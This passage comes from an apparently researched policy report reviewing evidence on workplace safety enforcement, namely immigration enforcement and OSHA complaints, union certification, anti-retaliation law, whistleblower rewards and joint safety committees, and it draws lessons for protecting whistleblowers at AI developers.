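| All-Hispanic and non-Hispanic workforces | At least 500 | −32% | +30% |
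| Most Hispanic fifth and the rest | At least 96 | −9% | +4% |
| Most Hispanic fifth and the rest | At least 500 | −14% | +7% |

Grittner and Johnson put more trust in the larger county-industries because they estimated the Hispanic share from a 1% sample of the population, which is unreliable for small groups. No county-industry had an entirely Hispanic workforce, so the first two rows extrapolate beyond the data. The last two rows are closer to what happened in real places. In the most Hispanic fifth, about a third of workers were Hispanic on average.

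The injury figures are relative to county-industries without Hispanic workers, where injuries fell by 5% after the programme arrived, or by 8% among the larger ones. With this fall included, injuries in an all-Hispanic workforce rose by about 11%, or 22% among the larger county-industries, and they barely changed in the most Hispanic fifth. Grittner and Johnson suggest that the programme reduced employment, perhaps especially in risky jobs, and so made work slightly safer overall. The relative figures measure the harm correctly if the most Hispanic industries would otherwise have become safer by the same amount, but overstate it if not.

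Secure Communities reached counties near the Mexican border first, and its rollout overlapped with a deep recession that hit construction hard. Either could have distorted the results. The calculation compares each industry in a county with its own past, which removes any lasting differences between border counties and others. The results also held after adjusting for the severity of the recession. Complaints fell in the year the programme began and by more in later years, as expected if the programme was the cause.

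### How far to trust the figures

Grittner and Johnson counted the inspections that complaints triggered, not the complaints themselves, so a complaint that OSHA resolved by phone does not appear in their data. They say that most complaints lead to an inspection, but GAO's account of the rules suggests that if frightened workers had kept complaining without signing their names, OSHA would have sent more faxes and fewer inspectors. The data would then show fewer complaints. That would still be bad for those workers, but the remedy might be to inspect after more unsigned complaints instead of persuading more people to speak.

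They measured injuries in a similar way, by counting inspections after a death or after an accident that put three or more workers in hospital. Most workplace injuries are less severe and don't appear in the data. Employers are legally required to report the severe accidents, but some may not, particularly if they expect their workers to stay quiet. That would hide injuries after the programme began, so the true increase could be larger than the estimate.

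Such accidents are also rare, which makes the percentages less reliable than the direction of the change. The average county-industry had only 0.4 accident inspections a year. A rise of 0.16 in the asinh of a count means an increase of about 16% only when counts are large. Going from no accidents to one raises the asinh by 0.88, and an increase from zero can't be expressed as a percentage.

In a later version, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson (2021) again conclude that complaints fell substantially and injuries rose at workplaces with Hispanic workers, but the figures differ. According to Hazards, a British magazine about workplace safety, complaints fell by 50% at workplaces with many Hispanic workers and by less than 10% at those with few, while safety violations rose by 150% and 20% respectively. The fall in complaints looks much larger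 than in the 2020 draft, but some of the difference may come from the change in method, because the draft compared all-Hispanic with non-Hispanic workforces.

It is also unclear how fewer complaints could have led to so many more injuries. If complaint inspections reach one workplace in 570 each year and a third of them stop, about one workplace in 1,700 goes without a visit it would have had. Even if each of those visits would have cut injuries by 9.4%, as in California, total injuries would rise by less than 0.01%. Complaint inspections are probably more common in construction and manufacturing than elsewhere, but they would have to be thousands of times more common to explain the results.

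Grittner and Johnson argue that employers noticed their workers had become less likely to complain, and spent less on safety as a result. The increase in violations supports this. But the yearly chance of a complaint inspection would have fallen only from about 0.18% to 0.12%, which would hardly have mattered to employers who were carefully weighing up fines, as in Becker's model of deterrence. Employers may have greatly overestimated the chance of an inspection to begin with, as people often do with rare and unpleasant events.

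Frightened workers may also have stopped objecting to their supervisors or refusing dangerous jobs. Grittner and Johnson mention that injured workers may also have stopped claiming compensation. Employers pay higher insurance premiums when their workers claim, so fewer claims would make injuries cheaper for them. The study is therefore good evidence that work becomes more dangerous when workers are afraid to speak, but weaker evidence that complaints to the regulator had kept them safe.

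### What difference a union makes

In the 2020 draft, Secure Communities had no effect on complaints or injuries at workplaces where a union represented the workers. A union can complain on workers' behalf, so they don't have to give their names. In the later version, injuries rose by less than 10% at unionised workplaces, compared with almost 30% at non-union ones, according to Hazards. *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety* (2025), a summary by the Californian campaign group Worksafe, describes unionised workers as "largely shielded".

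However, unionised workplaces differ from others in many ways. They may be larger or have more experienced workers, and their Hispanic employees may be less likely to be undocumented. Any of these differences could have protected these workplaces from the programme's effects. Comparing them with non-union workplaces cannot rule this out, even within the same years and industries.

Sojourner and Yang dealt with this problem by studying close elections. When enough workers at an American workplace want a union, the National Labor Relations Board holds a vote, and the union wins the right to represent them with a majority. A workplace where 51% voted in favour is probably much like one where 49% did, but only the first gets a certified union. This is a regression discontinuity design like Li and Singleton's, with the vote share in place of the injury rate.

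One study linked OSHA's inspection records to 31,052 workplaces that held union elections between 1985 and 2009. It included only elections with at least 20 votes and workplaces with no sign of an earlier union. Certification increased inspections, violations and penalties. An earlier version of the paper estimated each effect at about 8% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much workplaces vary. In the published sample, there were about three inspections a year per 100 workplaces after the election, with a standard deviation of 11. An effect of 8% would therefore add roughly 0.9 inspections a year per 100 workplaces, an increase of nearly a third.

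Certification had a much larger effect on who took part in inspections. Workers have the right to accompany an inspector and attend the meetings before and after the visit, but few do so without a union. Before the elections, union representatives attended an average of only 2% of inspections in the sample. The earlier version found that certification increased the share of inspections with a labour representative by 27 percentage points. A representative who works there every day can point out machines that management would prefer to keep from the inspector, which may be one reason violations also rose.

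The design passed one of its two main checks. Before the vote, workplaces where unions later narrowly won looked no different from those where they narrowly lost. It failed the other because the number of elections changed sharply at the 50% line instead of varying smoothly. Unions or employers may have tipped some of the closest votes, in which case narrow winners and losers might differ in ways that the data do not show. Sojourner and Yang reduced this risk by adjusting for each workplace's record before the election.

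These results probably understate what an established union can do. Only about half of newly certified unions sign a first contract, so many of the "unionised" workplaces in the study never had a functioning agreement. Close votes are also weak evidence about workplaces where nearly everyone wants a union, which may be more like the unionised workplaces in Grittner and Johnson's study, where the protection seemed strong.

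More enforcement has not clearly led to fewer injuries. Sojourner and Yang could not measure injuries well because OSHA's records contained only about two-fifths of the workplace deaths in a more complete federal count. They cite a study by Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2018) that applied the same kind of design to better accident data and found that unions had no effect on accident rates. The increase in inspections was too small to have a visible effect on those rates. If there were 0.9 extra inspections per 100 workplaces and each reduced injuries at the inspected workplace by 9.4%, total injuries would fall by less than 0.1% in a year. But the result is evidence against the idea that unions that narrowly win certification make work much safer in other ways, such as by bargaining for better equipment.

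A rise in recorded violations can mean that companies are behaving worse or that inspectors are finding more. Violations rose at workplaces with many Hispanic workers after Secure Communities, which Grittner and Johnson interpreted as a sign that employers had become more careless. Violations also rose after union elections, but Sojourner and Yang attributed that increase to stronger enforcement. Both interpretations are reasonable given what else changed in each case, but a regulator could not tell which explanation applied from the number of violations alone.

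Unions may matter most where legal protection is weak. Since 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Act has banned employers from punishing workers who complain, but Grittner and Johnson describe enforcement of this ban as "infamously non-existent". A 1990 government review found that even OSHA's inspectors did not believe the ban worked.

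## Protecting and paying people who report

While OSHA was neglecting the federal ban on retaliation, state courts were creating a stronger one. Most employment in the US is at will, meaning an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason. The courts made an exception for workers fired for following the state's public policy or refusing to violate it.

In 1959, a California court ruled that a union could not fire an employee for refusing to lie to the state legislature. An Indiana court extended this public policy exception in 1973 to a woman who had claimed workers' compensation for an injury at work. In 1981, an Illinois court extended it to whistleblowing, in the case of a man who told the police that a colleague might be breaking the law. Fifteen states had adopted the exception by 1980, and 42 had by 1990. In states without it, employers could still retaliate. In 1991, an Alabama court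 dismissed the case of a worker who had reported hazards to OSHA and lost his job, because it thought protecting such workers was up to the legislature.

The exception is a serious threat to employers because a worker who wins can collect lost pay and punitive damages, which have no upper limit.

### What happened to injuries

Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, used the different adoption dates as a natural experiment. They compared how injuries changed in states that had just adopted the exception with how they changed over the same years in states that had not. In its simplest form, their calculation is:

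ln(injuries per 1,000 workers) = θ × P + state effect + year effect

P is 0 before a state adopts the exception and 1 afterwards. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as how dangerous their industries are, and the year effect removes nationwide changes. In their 2022 draft, Johnson, Schwab and Koval estimated θ at −0.137, which means injuries fell by 12.8%, since e^−0.137 is 0.872.

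They measured injuries as Grittner and Johnson did, by the number of inspections OSHA made after deaths and severe accidents. They also used the number of deaths at work that states reported to the National Safety Council, a separate organisation whose figures start in 1970. The table shows their results converted into percentages.

| What the calculation allows for | Serious accidents (OSHA) | Deaths (National Safety Council) |
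|---|---|---|
| State and year only | −12.8% | −12.5% |
| Also other laws, politics and the number of programmed inspections | −11.3% | −12.4% |
| Also different changes in each region | −9.1% | −10.2% |
| Also a separate long-term trend for each state | −10.6% | −10.3% |

The draft summarizes this as a fall of 11 to 13%. The last row is the most demanding test, and its results are less certain than the others because there would be a 5 to 10% chance of seeing an effect that large even if the exception did nothing. But the two sets of records cover different years and states and still agree closely, which is reassuring.

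The effect is also large enough to matter nationally. Between 1980 and 1994, the share of American jobs in states with the exception rose from 39% to 84%, while the rate of fatal injuries fell by 41%. If the exception cut that rate by 12.4%, extending it to another 45% of jobs would have reduced the national rate by about 5.6%, or 14% of the total fall.

### Other explanations for the fall

In the five years before states adopted the exception, their injury rates followed the same path as other states', which suggests that they weren't already becoming safer than the rest. Their rates then fell, mostly in the year after adoption, and stayed lower for at least five years. Judges can adopt the exception only when a suitable case reaches them, and an earlier study found that neither politics nor the economy predicted when they would. Johnson and colleagues also assigned adoption dates to states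 at random 10,000 times, and only 106 of those assignments produced an effect as large as the real one.

None of the obvious alternative explanations fits the timing. Johnson and colleagues checked whether dangerous jobs had moved to states where employers could still fire people freely. They found no consistent change in manufacturing's share of employment, although one version of the calculation showed a drop of 1.3 percentage points. Deaths outside work did not fall in the states that limited firing, as they might have if life there had become safer in general, and the number of programmed OSHA inspections did not clearly change.

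The best evidence that employers changed their behaviour comes from inspections. OSHA scores each violation from 0 to 10 according to how bad an injury it could cause and how likely that injury is. Johnson and colleagues added up the scores from about 317,000 programmed inspections, which are not triggered by complaints. After a state adopted the exception, the total fell by about 13% with the fullest set of controls. With only state and year effects, the fall was about 4% and could easily have been chance. The 13% figure also excludes construction, where many workers are on short contracts that the exception does not cover. With construction included, the fall was about 7%.

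None of these tests counts complaints or compensation claims, so they don't show how the exception made work safer. It protected workers who claimed compensation as well as those who reported hazards, and a claim usually raises the employer's insurance premium. Up to half of eligible injuries never lead to a claim, so even a modest rise in claims could have cost employers far more than a few extra OSHA visits. However, state laws that banned retaliation only for compensation claims had no measurable effect on injuries, which weakens the insurance explanation. If most of the benefit did come through insurance, a similar protection for AI staff would achieve less, because an AI developer's premium doesn't rise when an employee reports a skipped test.

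### Large penalties and strong unions

Many states passed their own, usually weaker, bans on retaliation. Of the 35 states with whistleblower statutes, only Montana and New Jersey allowed punitive damages, and in about half of the 35, a worker could win only reinstatement and back pay. According to the published paper's abstract, statutes improved safety only when employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them.

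The draft's evidence for this is weaker than that sentence suggests. In the simplest calculation, serious accidents fell by 13.2% after a state passed a whistleblower statute with punitive damages, and by 7.8% after it passed one without. The first figure depends on two states. In the most demanding calculation, only the statutes without punitive damages seemed to help. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading much into that result because there are too few states to support such a demanding calculation, but the same shortage weakens the result they prefer. It is reasonable to expect larger penalties to deter more retaliation, but this study can't establish how large they need to be.

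The difference between workplaces with and without unions was clearer. In the simplest calculation, the exception reduced serious accidents by about 20% at unionised workplaces and 12% at others, though the 12% figure could have been due to chance. In the most detailed calculation, the reductions were 23% and 1%. States with right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues, saw no clear improvement.

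This is a little surprising, because many union contracts already required employers to have a good reason for firing someone. Johnson and colleagues suggest that unions told workers about their new rights and helped them use those rights. The exception doesn't make workers more likely to speak up if they have never heard of it or can't find a lawyer. Staff at an AI developer may be better informed than most workers and more able to afford a lawyer, but without a union or something like one, they can't assume the 20% figure applies to them.

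Workers who report a danger may also lack protection if it breaks no law. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) describes a nurse in Georgia, Catherine Coward, who was fired after telling her managers that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible. She lost under the state's whistleblower statute because understaffing broke no law, and Georgia has never adopted the public policy exception. Even in states that have, many courts now protect only workers who report something that a statute or constitution specifically prohibits. An AI engineer who reports a real danger that no law mentions could also be left unprotected.

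### A ban with no fine

The federal ban, section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, is hard for workers to use. A worker has only 30 days after the retaliation to file a complaint with OSHA, and then faces a high burden of proof. If OSHA takes no action or finds no violation, the worker may be unable to sue under the Act, according to a guide for employers on the legal news site Mondaq. An employer who loses may have to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages and compensation, but pays no fine.

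OSHA publishes the outcomes. From fiscal year 2018 to 2023, it decided 12,957 complaints under the Act:

- It found 105 to have merit, or 0.8%.
- Another 27% ended in a settlement.
- It dismissed 54%.
- Workers withdrew the remaining 19%.

OSHA may be right to dismiss a complaint, since employers sometimes have unrelated reasons for firing someone who has complained, and a settlement can be a good result for the worker. But the figures leave out complaints that OSHA never opened as cases. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009) reported that two of the five regional offices GAO visited had screened out more complaints than they investigated, and under this Act the offices didn't have to record the ones they screened out. In the first months of the Covid pandemic, OSHA opened investigations into only a fifth of 1,744 Covid-related retaliation complaints, according to the National Employment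 Law Project, a group that campaigns for workers.

Suppose an employer can avoid $50,000 in repairs by firing the only worker who would report a hazard. If the worker complains and has a 27% chance of recovering $80,000 in lost pay, the firing costs the employer $21,600 on average, which is less than the repairs. If the worker could also win $500,000 in punitive damages, the average cost would rise to $156,600. All of these numbers except the 27% are invented, but they illustrate why back pay alone is a poor deterrent, since the employer would have paid most of that money in wages anyway.

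Workers' chances also depend on how carefully their complaints are investigated. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010) checked case files under this Act and two similar laws against eight steps that OSHA's manual treats as essential. Investigators had missed at least one step in an estimated 80% of cases. In 44%, there was no sign that they had properly asked the worker for witnesses, and in 38% no sign that the worker had a fair chance to answer the employer's defence. None of the 39 supervisors in the four regions the auditors visited had completed both courses required for investigators.

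OSHA accepted the recommendations, and some of this may have improved since. But a decade later, the same auditors published a report on one region titled *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020). A budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut OSHA's whistleblower staff to 76, about two-thirds of the current number, according to JD Supra, another legal news site. It would also move other kinds of retaliation cases elsewhere, so the workload per investigator might not change much.

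To protect AI whistleblowers, a regulator would need to avoid both low penalties and poor investigations. Letting workers sue for punitive damages helps with both, because workers then don't depend on one agency and lawyers have a reason to take their cases.

### Paying for information

Even a good retaliation law mostly restores what a whistleblower has lost, while a reward can leave them better off. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the sanction that results from their tip, so a tip that leads to a $50 million penalty earns between $5 million and $15 million. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends a similar programme for AI.

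In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, a reward w reduces the cost of reporting from c to c − w. With ten witnesses and a cost equal to half the benefit, a reward that covers half the cost lowers the chance that nobody reports from 46% to 21%. In the earlier detection formula, with the same inspection and follow-up rates, the chance of catching the breach would rise from 31% to 42%. These figures assume that everyone who reports is certain to be paid, whereas the SEC pays only after it has won.

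The best direct evidence that rewards increase reporting comes from experiments. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Rewards could also deter people who would otherwise report out of conscience but dislike looking mercenary. Experiments conflict on whether this happens. A study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although the law entitled them to 15 to 25% of the money recovered. So people can still report mainly out of conscience when a reward is available, though the study covered only people who did report.

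The SEC's programme has an impressive record, recovering more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. But because the programme ran everywhere, nobody knows how much of this the SEC would have recovered without paying people who report. A comparison like the one Johnson and colleagues made between states would be much more informative.

It is also unclear how rewards affect the quality of reports. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 whistleblowers, or one for every 530 tips. The true success rate could be higher, because cases take years and some good tips never lead to a sanction. Critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to read all these tips, so each would have to get through two or three every working day.

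Drawing on a model by the economist Givati, Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they fail. But these tips still take up staff time, and in AI, telling a false tip from a true one may require an expert with access to the model. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips than the SEC, but each could take longer to check.

### What 30 famous whistleblowers can teach

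To learn what motivates whistleblowers, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable ones, compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They looked for 58 facts about each case in news reports, interviews and academic work. Where they lacked information, they gave a range. For example, if 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and another three might have, they would put the retaliation rate at 57 to 67%.

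| Feature of the case | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers in the sample first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. This suggests that many reported internally and found that it didn't work, which is worrying if an AI developer offers its employees no other way to report. At least 43% had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

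Beri and Baker chose their cases from lists of people who had succeeded in getting attention, so the sample can't show what makes reporting succeed. Suppose 500 people report anonymously and 500 under their own names, and 80 of the anonymous reports succeed but only 40 of the named ones. In this example, anonymity doubles the chance of success. But if journalists make half of the successful named whistleblowers famous and only one in 20 of the successful anonymous ones, a list of famous cases will contain 20 named people and four anonymous ones. Someone who looked only at the list might conclude that anonymity is rare and not very useful.

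The same problem affects the other figures. Retaliation may make a case more newsworthy, in which case 57 to 67% is too high for whistleblowers in general. But the sample leaves out people whom fear kept silent, so it probably understates how much fear matters. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits. They tried to gather information about colleagues who had stayed quiet, but it was too patchy to publish. With only 30 cases, the true share who seek anonymity could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 30%, even if the cases had been drawn from all whistleblowers.

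The 27% with a financial motive is also a poor guide to how rewards could affect reporting, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that might have paid them. The finding that nearly all were insiders seems more reliable. Insiders were also the majority of whistleblowers in the SEC's much larger programme, though their share was lower, at 62%.

### A percentage of what?

A percentage reward is worth little if the fine is small. If California paid a whistleblower 30% of its $1 million maximum fine under SB 53, and the whistleblower thought the case had an even chance of succeeding, the expected reward would be $150,000. An engineer who expected to lose $1 million in future earnings would need a fine of about $6.7 million to break even. Some AI researchers could lose much more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of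 $100 million.

Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% of the fine unless fines are high enough to make up the difference. The reward shouldn't exceed the fine, because a company and a whistleblower could then arrange a violation together and share the profit. Even a reward of 90% of California's maximum fine, with the same chance of success, would be worth only $450,000. Raising the fines would increase rewards further and also deter companies directly.

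Percentage rewards also give employees a financial reason to delay reporting a violation if the fine grows as the violation continues. The delay may be tolerable when the harm is a financial loss that a court can order the company to repay, but not when a dangerous model is already in use.

A reward set as a percentage of a fine also cannot help enforce a voluntary promise, such as those in the White House accord, because there is no fine to share. A regulator could instead pay a fixed sum from public funds for information that uncovers a serious danger, whether or not the company has broken a law. Officials would have to decide what counts as serious without a court's judgment to guide them. But they could pay soon after confirming the report, when a whistleblower who has just lost a salary is most likely to need the money.

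## Joint safety committees of workers and managers

Rewards and protection from retaliation help someone who has already noticed a danger and must decide, usually alone, whether to report it. A joint safety committee makes looking for dangers and reporting them part of a few workers' regular job. These workers then have less reason to leave it to a colleague, as witnesses may do in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma. But managers can still reject the committee's proposals.

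### Who sits on a committee and what it may do

The main international guidance is the *R164 Occupational Safety and Health Recommendation, 1981*, issued by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. It calls for workers to have at least as many seats on a joint committee as the employer. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) describes it as also calling for workers to elect their representatives, but the text leaves appointment to "national practice", so a country can follow it without holding elections. The recommendation isn't binding, though 117 countries had laws on safety committees by 2015.

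The ILO recommends that committee members have access to every part of the workplace, adequate safety information, paid time for the work, protection from dismissal, and the freedom to contact labour inspectors. It also recommends that employers consult them before making major changes. But members need only be able to "contribute" to decisions, so an employer who listens to them and then rejects their advice has still followed the recommendation.

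Bangladesh requires a safety committee in every factory with at least 50 workers. The committee has 6 to 12 members, half of them workers. If the factory has a union with bargaining rights, the union chooses the worker members. Otherwise, a council of workers and managers chooses them. Management appoints the committee's president, and the worker members choose the vice president. The committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter. It investigates accidents and organises fire drills. It can recommend improvements but not order them, and it can take a dispute to the government's labour inspectors.

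In Oregon, employee members of safety committees either volunteer or are elected by their peers, under *Section 654.182* of the Oregon Revised Statutes (2015). Accepting volunteers is simpler, but managers can encourage friendly employees to volunteer and discourage awkward ones. Employers must keep written records of each meeting, which the state can inspect. These committees also make recommendations, and Oregon OSHA's *Safety Committee and Safety Meeting* (2008) describes their purpose as a "non-adversarial, cooperative effort".

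### A randomised trial in Bangladesh

Bangladesh passed its law after the Rana Plaza building, which housed garment factories, collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules, and then hardly enforced them.

The factories' customers put more pressure on them. Twenty-nine multinational clothing buyers, including Walmart, Target and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety and promised to make their suppliers obey the law. A factory that failed one of the Alliance's programmes could lose all 29 buyers at once, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years.

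The Alliance planned to introduce its committee programme in stages, which let Boudreau choose at random which factories went first. She studied 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In 41 of them, the Alliance trained two workers and two managers from each committee for two days and approved a plan of activities. For the next six months, it demanded evidence within two or three days of each activity and followed up with phone calls and site visits. The other 43 factories waited until the study ended.

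Nearly all the factories already had a committee formally, so the trial measures the effect of getting existing committees to function rather than of creating new ones. At the start, 10% of the committees had never met, and only 15% had ever assessed the factory's risks. In 10% of factories, at least one worker member said that managers had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's activities.

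Researchers visited each factory at the start, after about five months and after about ten. They interviewed 20 randomly chosen workers each time, examined records, and on the last two visits checked conditions on the production floor. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80. Boudreau's basic calculation was:

later result = β × T + θ × result at the start + batch effect

T is 1 for factories in the programme and 0 for the others, so β is the programme's effect. The factories joined in six batches, and the batch effect removes any differences between the batches.

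After five months, the programme had raised compliance with the committee law by 0.22 standard deviations and observed safety by 0.16. Boudreau calls the safety improvement small. The change in compliance was larger than it sounds, because both figures come from indexes that average many measures, and such indexes vary less between factories than the individual measures do. Among the factories that had to wait for the programme, the compliance index had a standard deviation of only 0.26 at the start, so the programme raised the average factory's compliance by about four-fifths of a standard deviation on that index. The safety index had a standard deviation of 0.41, so safety rose by about two-fifths of a standard deviation.

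Committees in the programme did more of what the law required. By the second visit, 56% had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15% of the other committees. They also held about two meetings a quarter, compared with 1.3 for the others, and mentioned decisions more often in their minutes. However, worker members did not report speaking more in meetings, and other workers did not think the committee had gained authority over safety policy. Boudreau concludes that the committees helped mainly by improving the flow of information between workers and managers.

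Most of the safety improvement came from better conditions on the production floor. For example, workers were 9 to 18% more likely to be using guarded machines and wearing the right protective equipment. The factories made no faster progress on the building repairs that the Alliance had ordered, many of which required large investments. A committee that passes on information well may persuade managers to buy protective equipment, but this trial provides no evidence that it can persuade them to make major building repairs.

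The trial also showed how paperwork can mislead an enforcer. At 13 of the 36 factories that had started the programme by then, the Alliance's records listed a risk assessment by the committee, but Boudreau's team found that the committee had not done one. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance had a strong threat and plenty of documents, but discovering this took visits and interviews with committee members.

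### Why recorded injuries can rise when work gets safer

Boudreau expected active committees to encourage workers to report injuries, which would make injury records a poor measure of safety. She therefore compared three sources. Her own team's observations depended least on what workers chose to report. The factories' medical clinics logged their visitors but did not use the logs for official reporting. The injury registers, which factories keep for the government, depended most on whether anyone recorded an injury.

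The three sources differed roughly as she expected. Observed safety improved, and the share of workers visiting the clinic each day was 15 to 16% lower than in the other factories, where it averaged 1.1%. Registered injuries were about 25% higher. Minor injuries accounted for the increase, while major ones fell slightly.

Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records 20% of them. If a new committee reduces injuries to 85 but gets the factory to record 30%, recorded injuries will rise from 20 to about 26. Anyone who judged the factory by its records would think the committee had made it more dangerous.

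Other results support this interpretation. Workers in the programme were 75% more likely to tell the researchers that they had had an accident, and the committees were responsible for investigating accidents, which should make records more complete. Boudreau also considered whether workers avoided the clinic because they feared punishment for not wearing protective equipment, and found that those in the programme were just as likely as other workers to say they would report an injury there.

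This evidence is inconclusive. The clinic logs covered only 62 factories, and a fall that large would occur by chance 7 to 10% of the time. The increase in registered injuries could also easily have been due to chance. Still, a regulator should be slow to punish any organisation, including an AI developer, for reporting more incidents just after it sets up a committee to find them.

### Which factories improved, and for how long

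Boudreau also compared factories where managers frequently met workers to discuss production with those where they met less often, using the frequency of meetings as a sign of how well managed a factory was. The table shows the programme's effects in standard deviations, based on the basic calculation, which gives a safety effect of 0.14 after five months. The figure of 0.16 comes from a version that adjusts for more differences between factories.

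| Outcome | Visit | All factories | Worse managed | Better managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | 5 months | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Compliance with the committee law | 10 months | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Observed safety | 5 months | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Observed safety | 10 months | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | 5 months | −0.15 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
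| Job satisfaction and well-being | 10 months | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

After five months, the gains were concentrated in the better-managed factories. The evidence for this is good for compliance but weaker for safety, where a gap that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. In the worse-managed factories, workers became less satisfied with their jobs, though this effect had gone by the last visit. Boudreau suggests that these workers may have learned from the programme that their employer was unwilling or unable to work with them. An outside enforcer can make a company hold committee meetings, but the companies that most need a committee may be the least able to use one.

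By the last visit, the Alliance had stopped its intensive monitoring. Compliance was still higher in the programme factories, but the difference in safety had shrunk to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. The benefit may not have faded, since 0.08 was not significantly different from the earlier effect either. The other factories had also become safer, perhaps because their managers generally knew they would join the programme later. Some may have learned from sister factories in the programme, since 69% of the factories belonged to companies with more than one factory.

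Boudreau found no sign that the committees reduced wages, employment or productivity. She could rule out a fall in productivity of more than about 3%, so active committees seem to have cost the factories little. Nobody died at any of the factories during the trial, so it provides no direct evidence about disasters. This limitation matters for frontier AI because developers' safety policies are mostly about rare and extreme harms.

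### Does it matter who chooses the worker members?

The best-known research on whether joint safety committees reduce injuries used a 1990 survey of British workplaces. Reilly and colleagues (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, sorted 432 factories into eight groups by how they managed safety. They estimated that factories where managers decided everything had 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees, and that factories where unions chose all the worker members of a safety committee had 5.7 fewer per 1,000. The British government and its safety agencies used this finding to argue that union safety committees cut injuries by half. The TUC, the federation of British unions, cited the research in *The Union Effect* as evidence that unions improve safety.

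But even these estimates are little help in deciding who should choose the members. The reduction was 4.9 injuries per 1,000 where unions chose none of the workers on the committee, nearly as large as where they chose all of them, but only 3.4 where they chose some. It would be odd if all-union and non-union committees both worked better than mixed ones.

Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, could not reproduce the result using the same survey. The original analysis used 42 variables to explain injuries at 432 factories, so some of its groups were tiny; two of the eight types of safety arrangement had only 13 factories each. Small differences in how Nichols and colleagues built their sample changed the result, and neither all-union nor non-union safety committees had a clear effect in their analysis.

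Factories where workers had a voice through any formal arrangement had 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees, compared with 3.4 where management decided alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a 1998 survey with a broader definition of injury, the rates were 15.6 and 16.3, which is no real evidence of a difference.

Simple comparisons like these can hide a benefit if dangerous workplaces are more likely to have unions and committees. *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain* (Litwin, 2000) found that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there, although Nichols and colleagues criticise its statistical methods. When Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for unions and committees being more common in dangerous workplaces, they estimated from the 1998 data an injury rate of 26 per 1,000 with a workers' voice and 36 without.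 Their correction relied on average pay to help separate cause from effect, so it would give the wrong answer if pay is related to injuries for other reasons, such as dangerous jobs paying more.

Other researchers who used the 1998 survey reached conflicting conclusions. According to Nichols and colleagues, Fenn and Ashby found more reported injuries and illnesses where workers had these arrangements. Committees may do nothing, they may be set up where work is more dangerous, or they may lead to more injuries and illnesses being reported, as may have happened in Bangladesh. Nichols and colleagues conclude only that employers should not manage safety alone, and even that is a generous reading of their mixed results. British regulators had no good reason to promise that union committees would halve injuries.

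Oregon provides a better comparison because it required committees by law in 1991. OSHA enforcement at the state's unionised workplaces was considerably stronger over the next two years than over the previous two, but it was only slightly stronger at workplaces without a union. The committees therefore seem to have added to what unions were already doing, including bringing in more inspections, but not to have filled the role of a union where there was none. These records measure enforcement, so they don't show whether anyone was safer as a result.

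In a wider review, *Effectiveness of joint health and safety committees*, Yassi, Lockhart and colleagues (2013) examined 31 studies to find out why committees succeed in some workplaces and fail in others. The factors they identified included training, a suitable mix of members and the support of senior managers. They particularly emphasized a clear, broad mandate and power that comes from legislation, a union or both. But they found few details about how to put this into practice and called for experiments.

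Boudreau's trial is the kind of experiment they wanted, and there are still few like it. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), which summarises 53 reviews of attempts to make work safer, describes most of the underlying studies as short-term. Only three of 90 evaluations of safety training measured accidents or injuries.

### When managers can ignore the committee

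The Public Employees Federation, a union for about 57,000 professional and technical workers employed by New York State, had most of what Yassi and colleagues recommend. In 1985 it negotiated a system of more than 200 local committees, with higher-level committees for each agency and for the whole state. The local committees met every quarter, inspected workplaces and investigated accidents. The agreement also provided money for safety, and more than 500 managers and 500 union members took a two-day training course.

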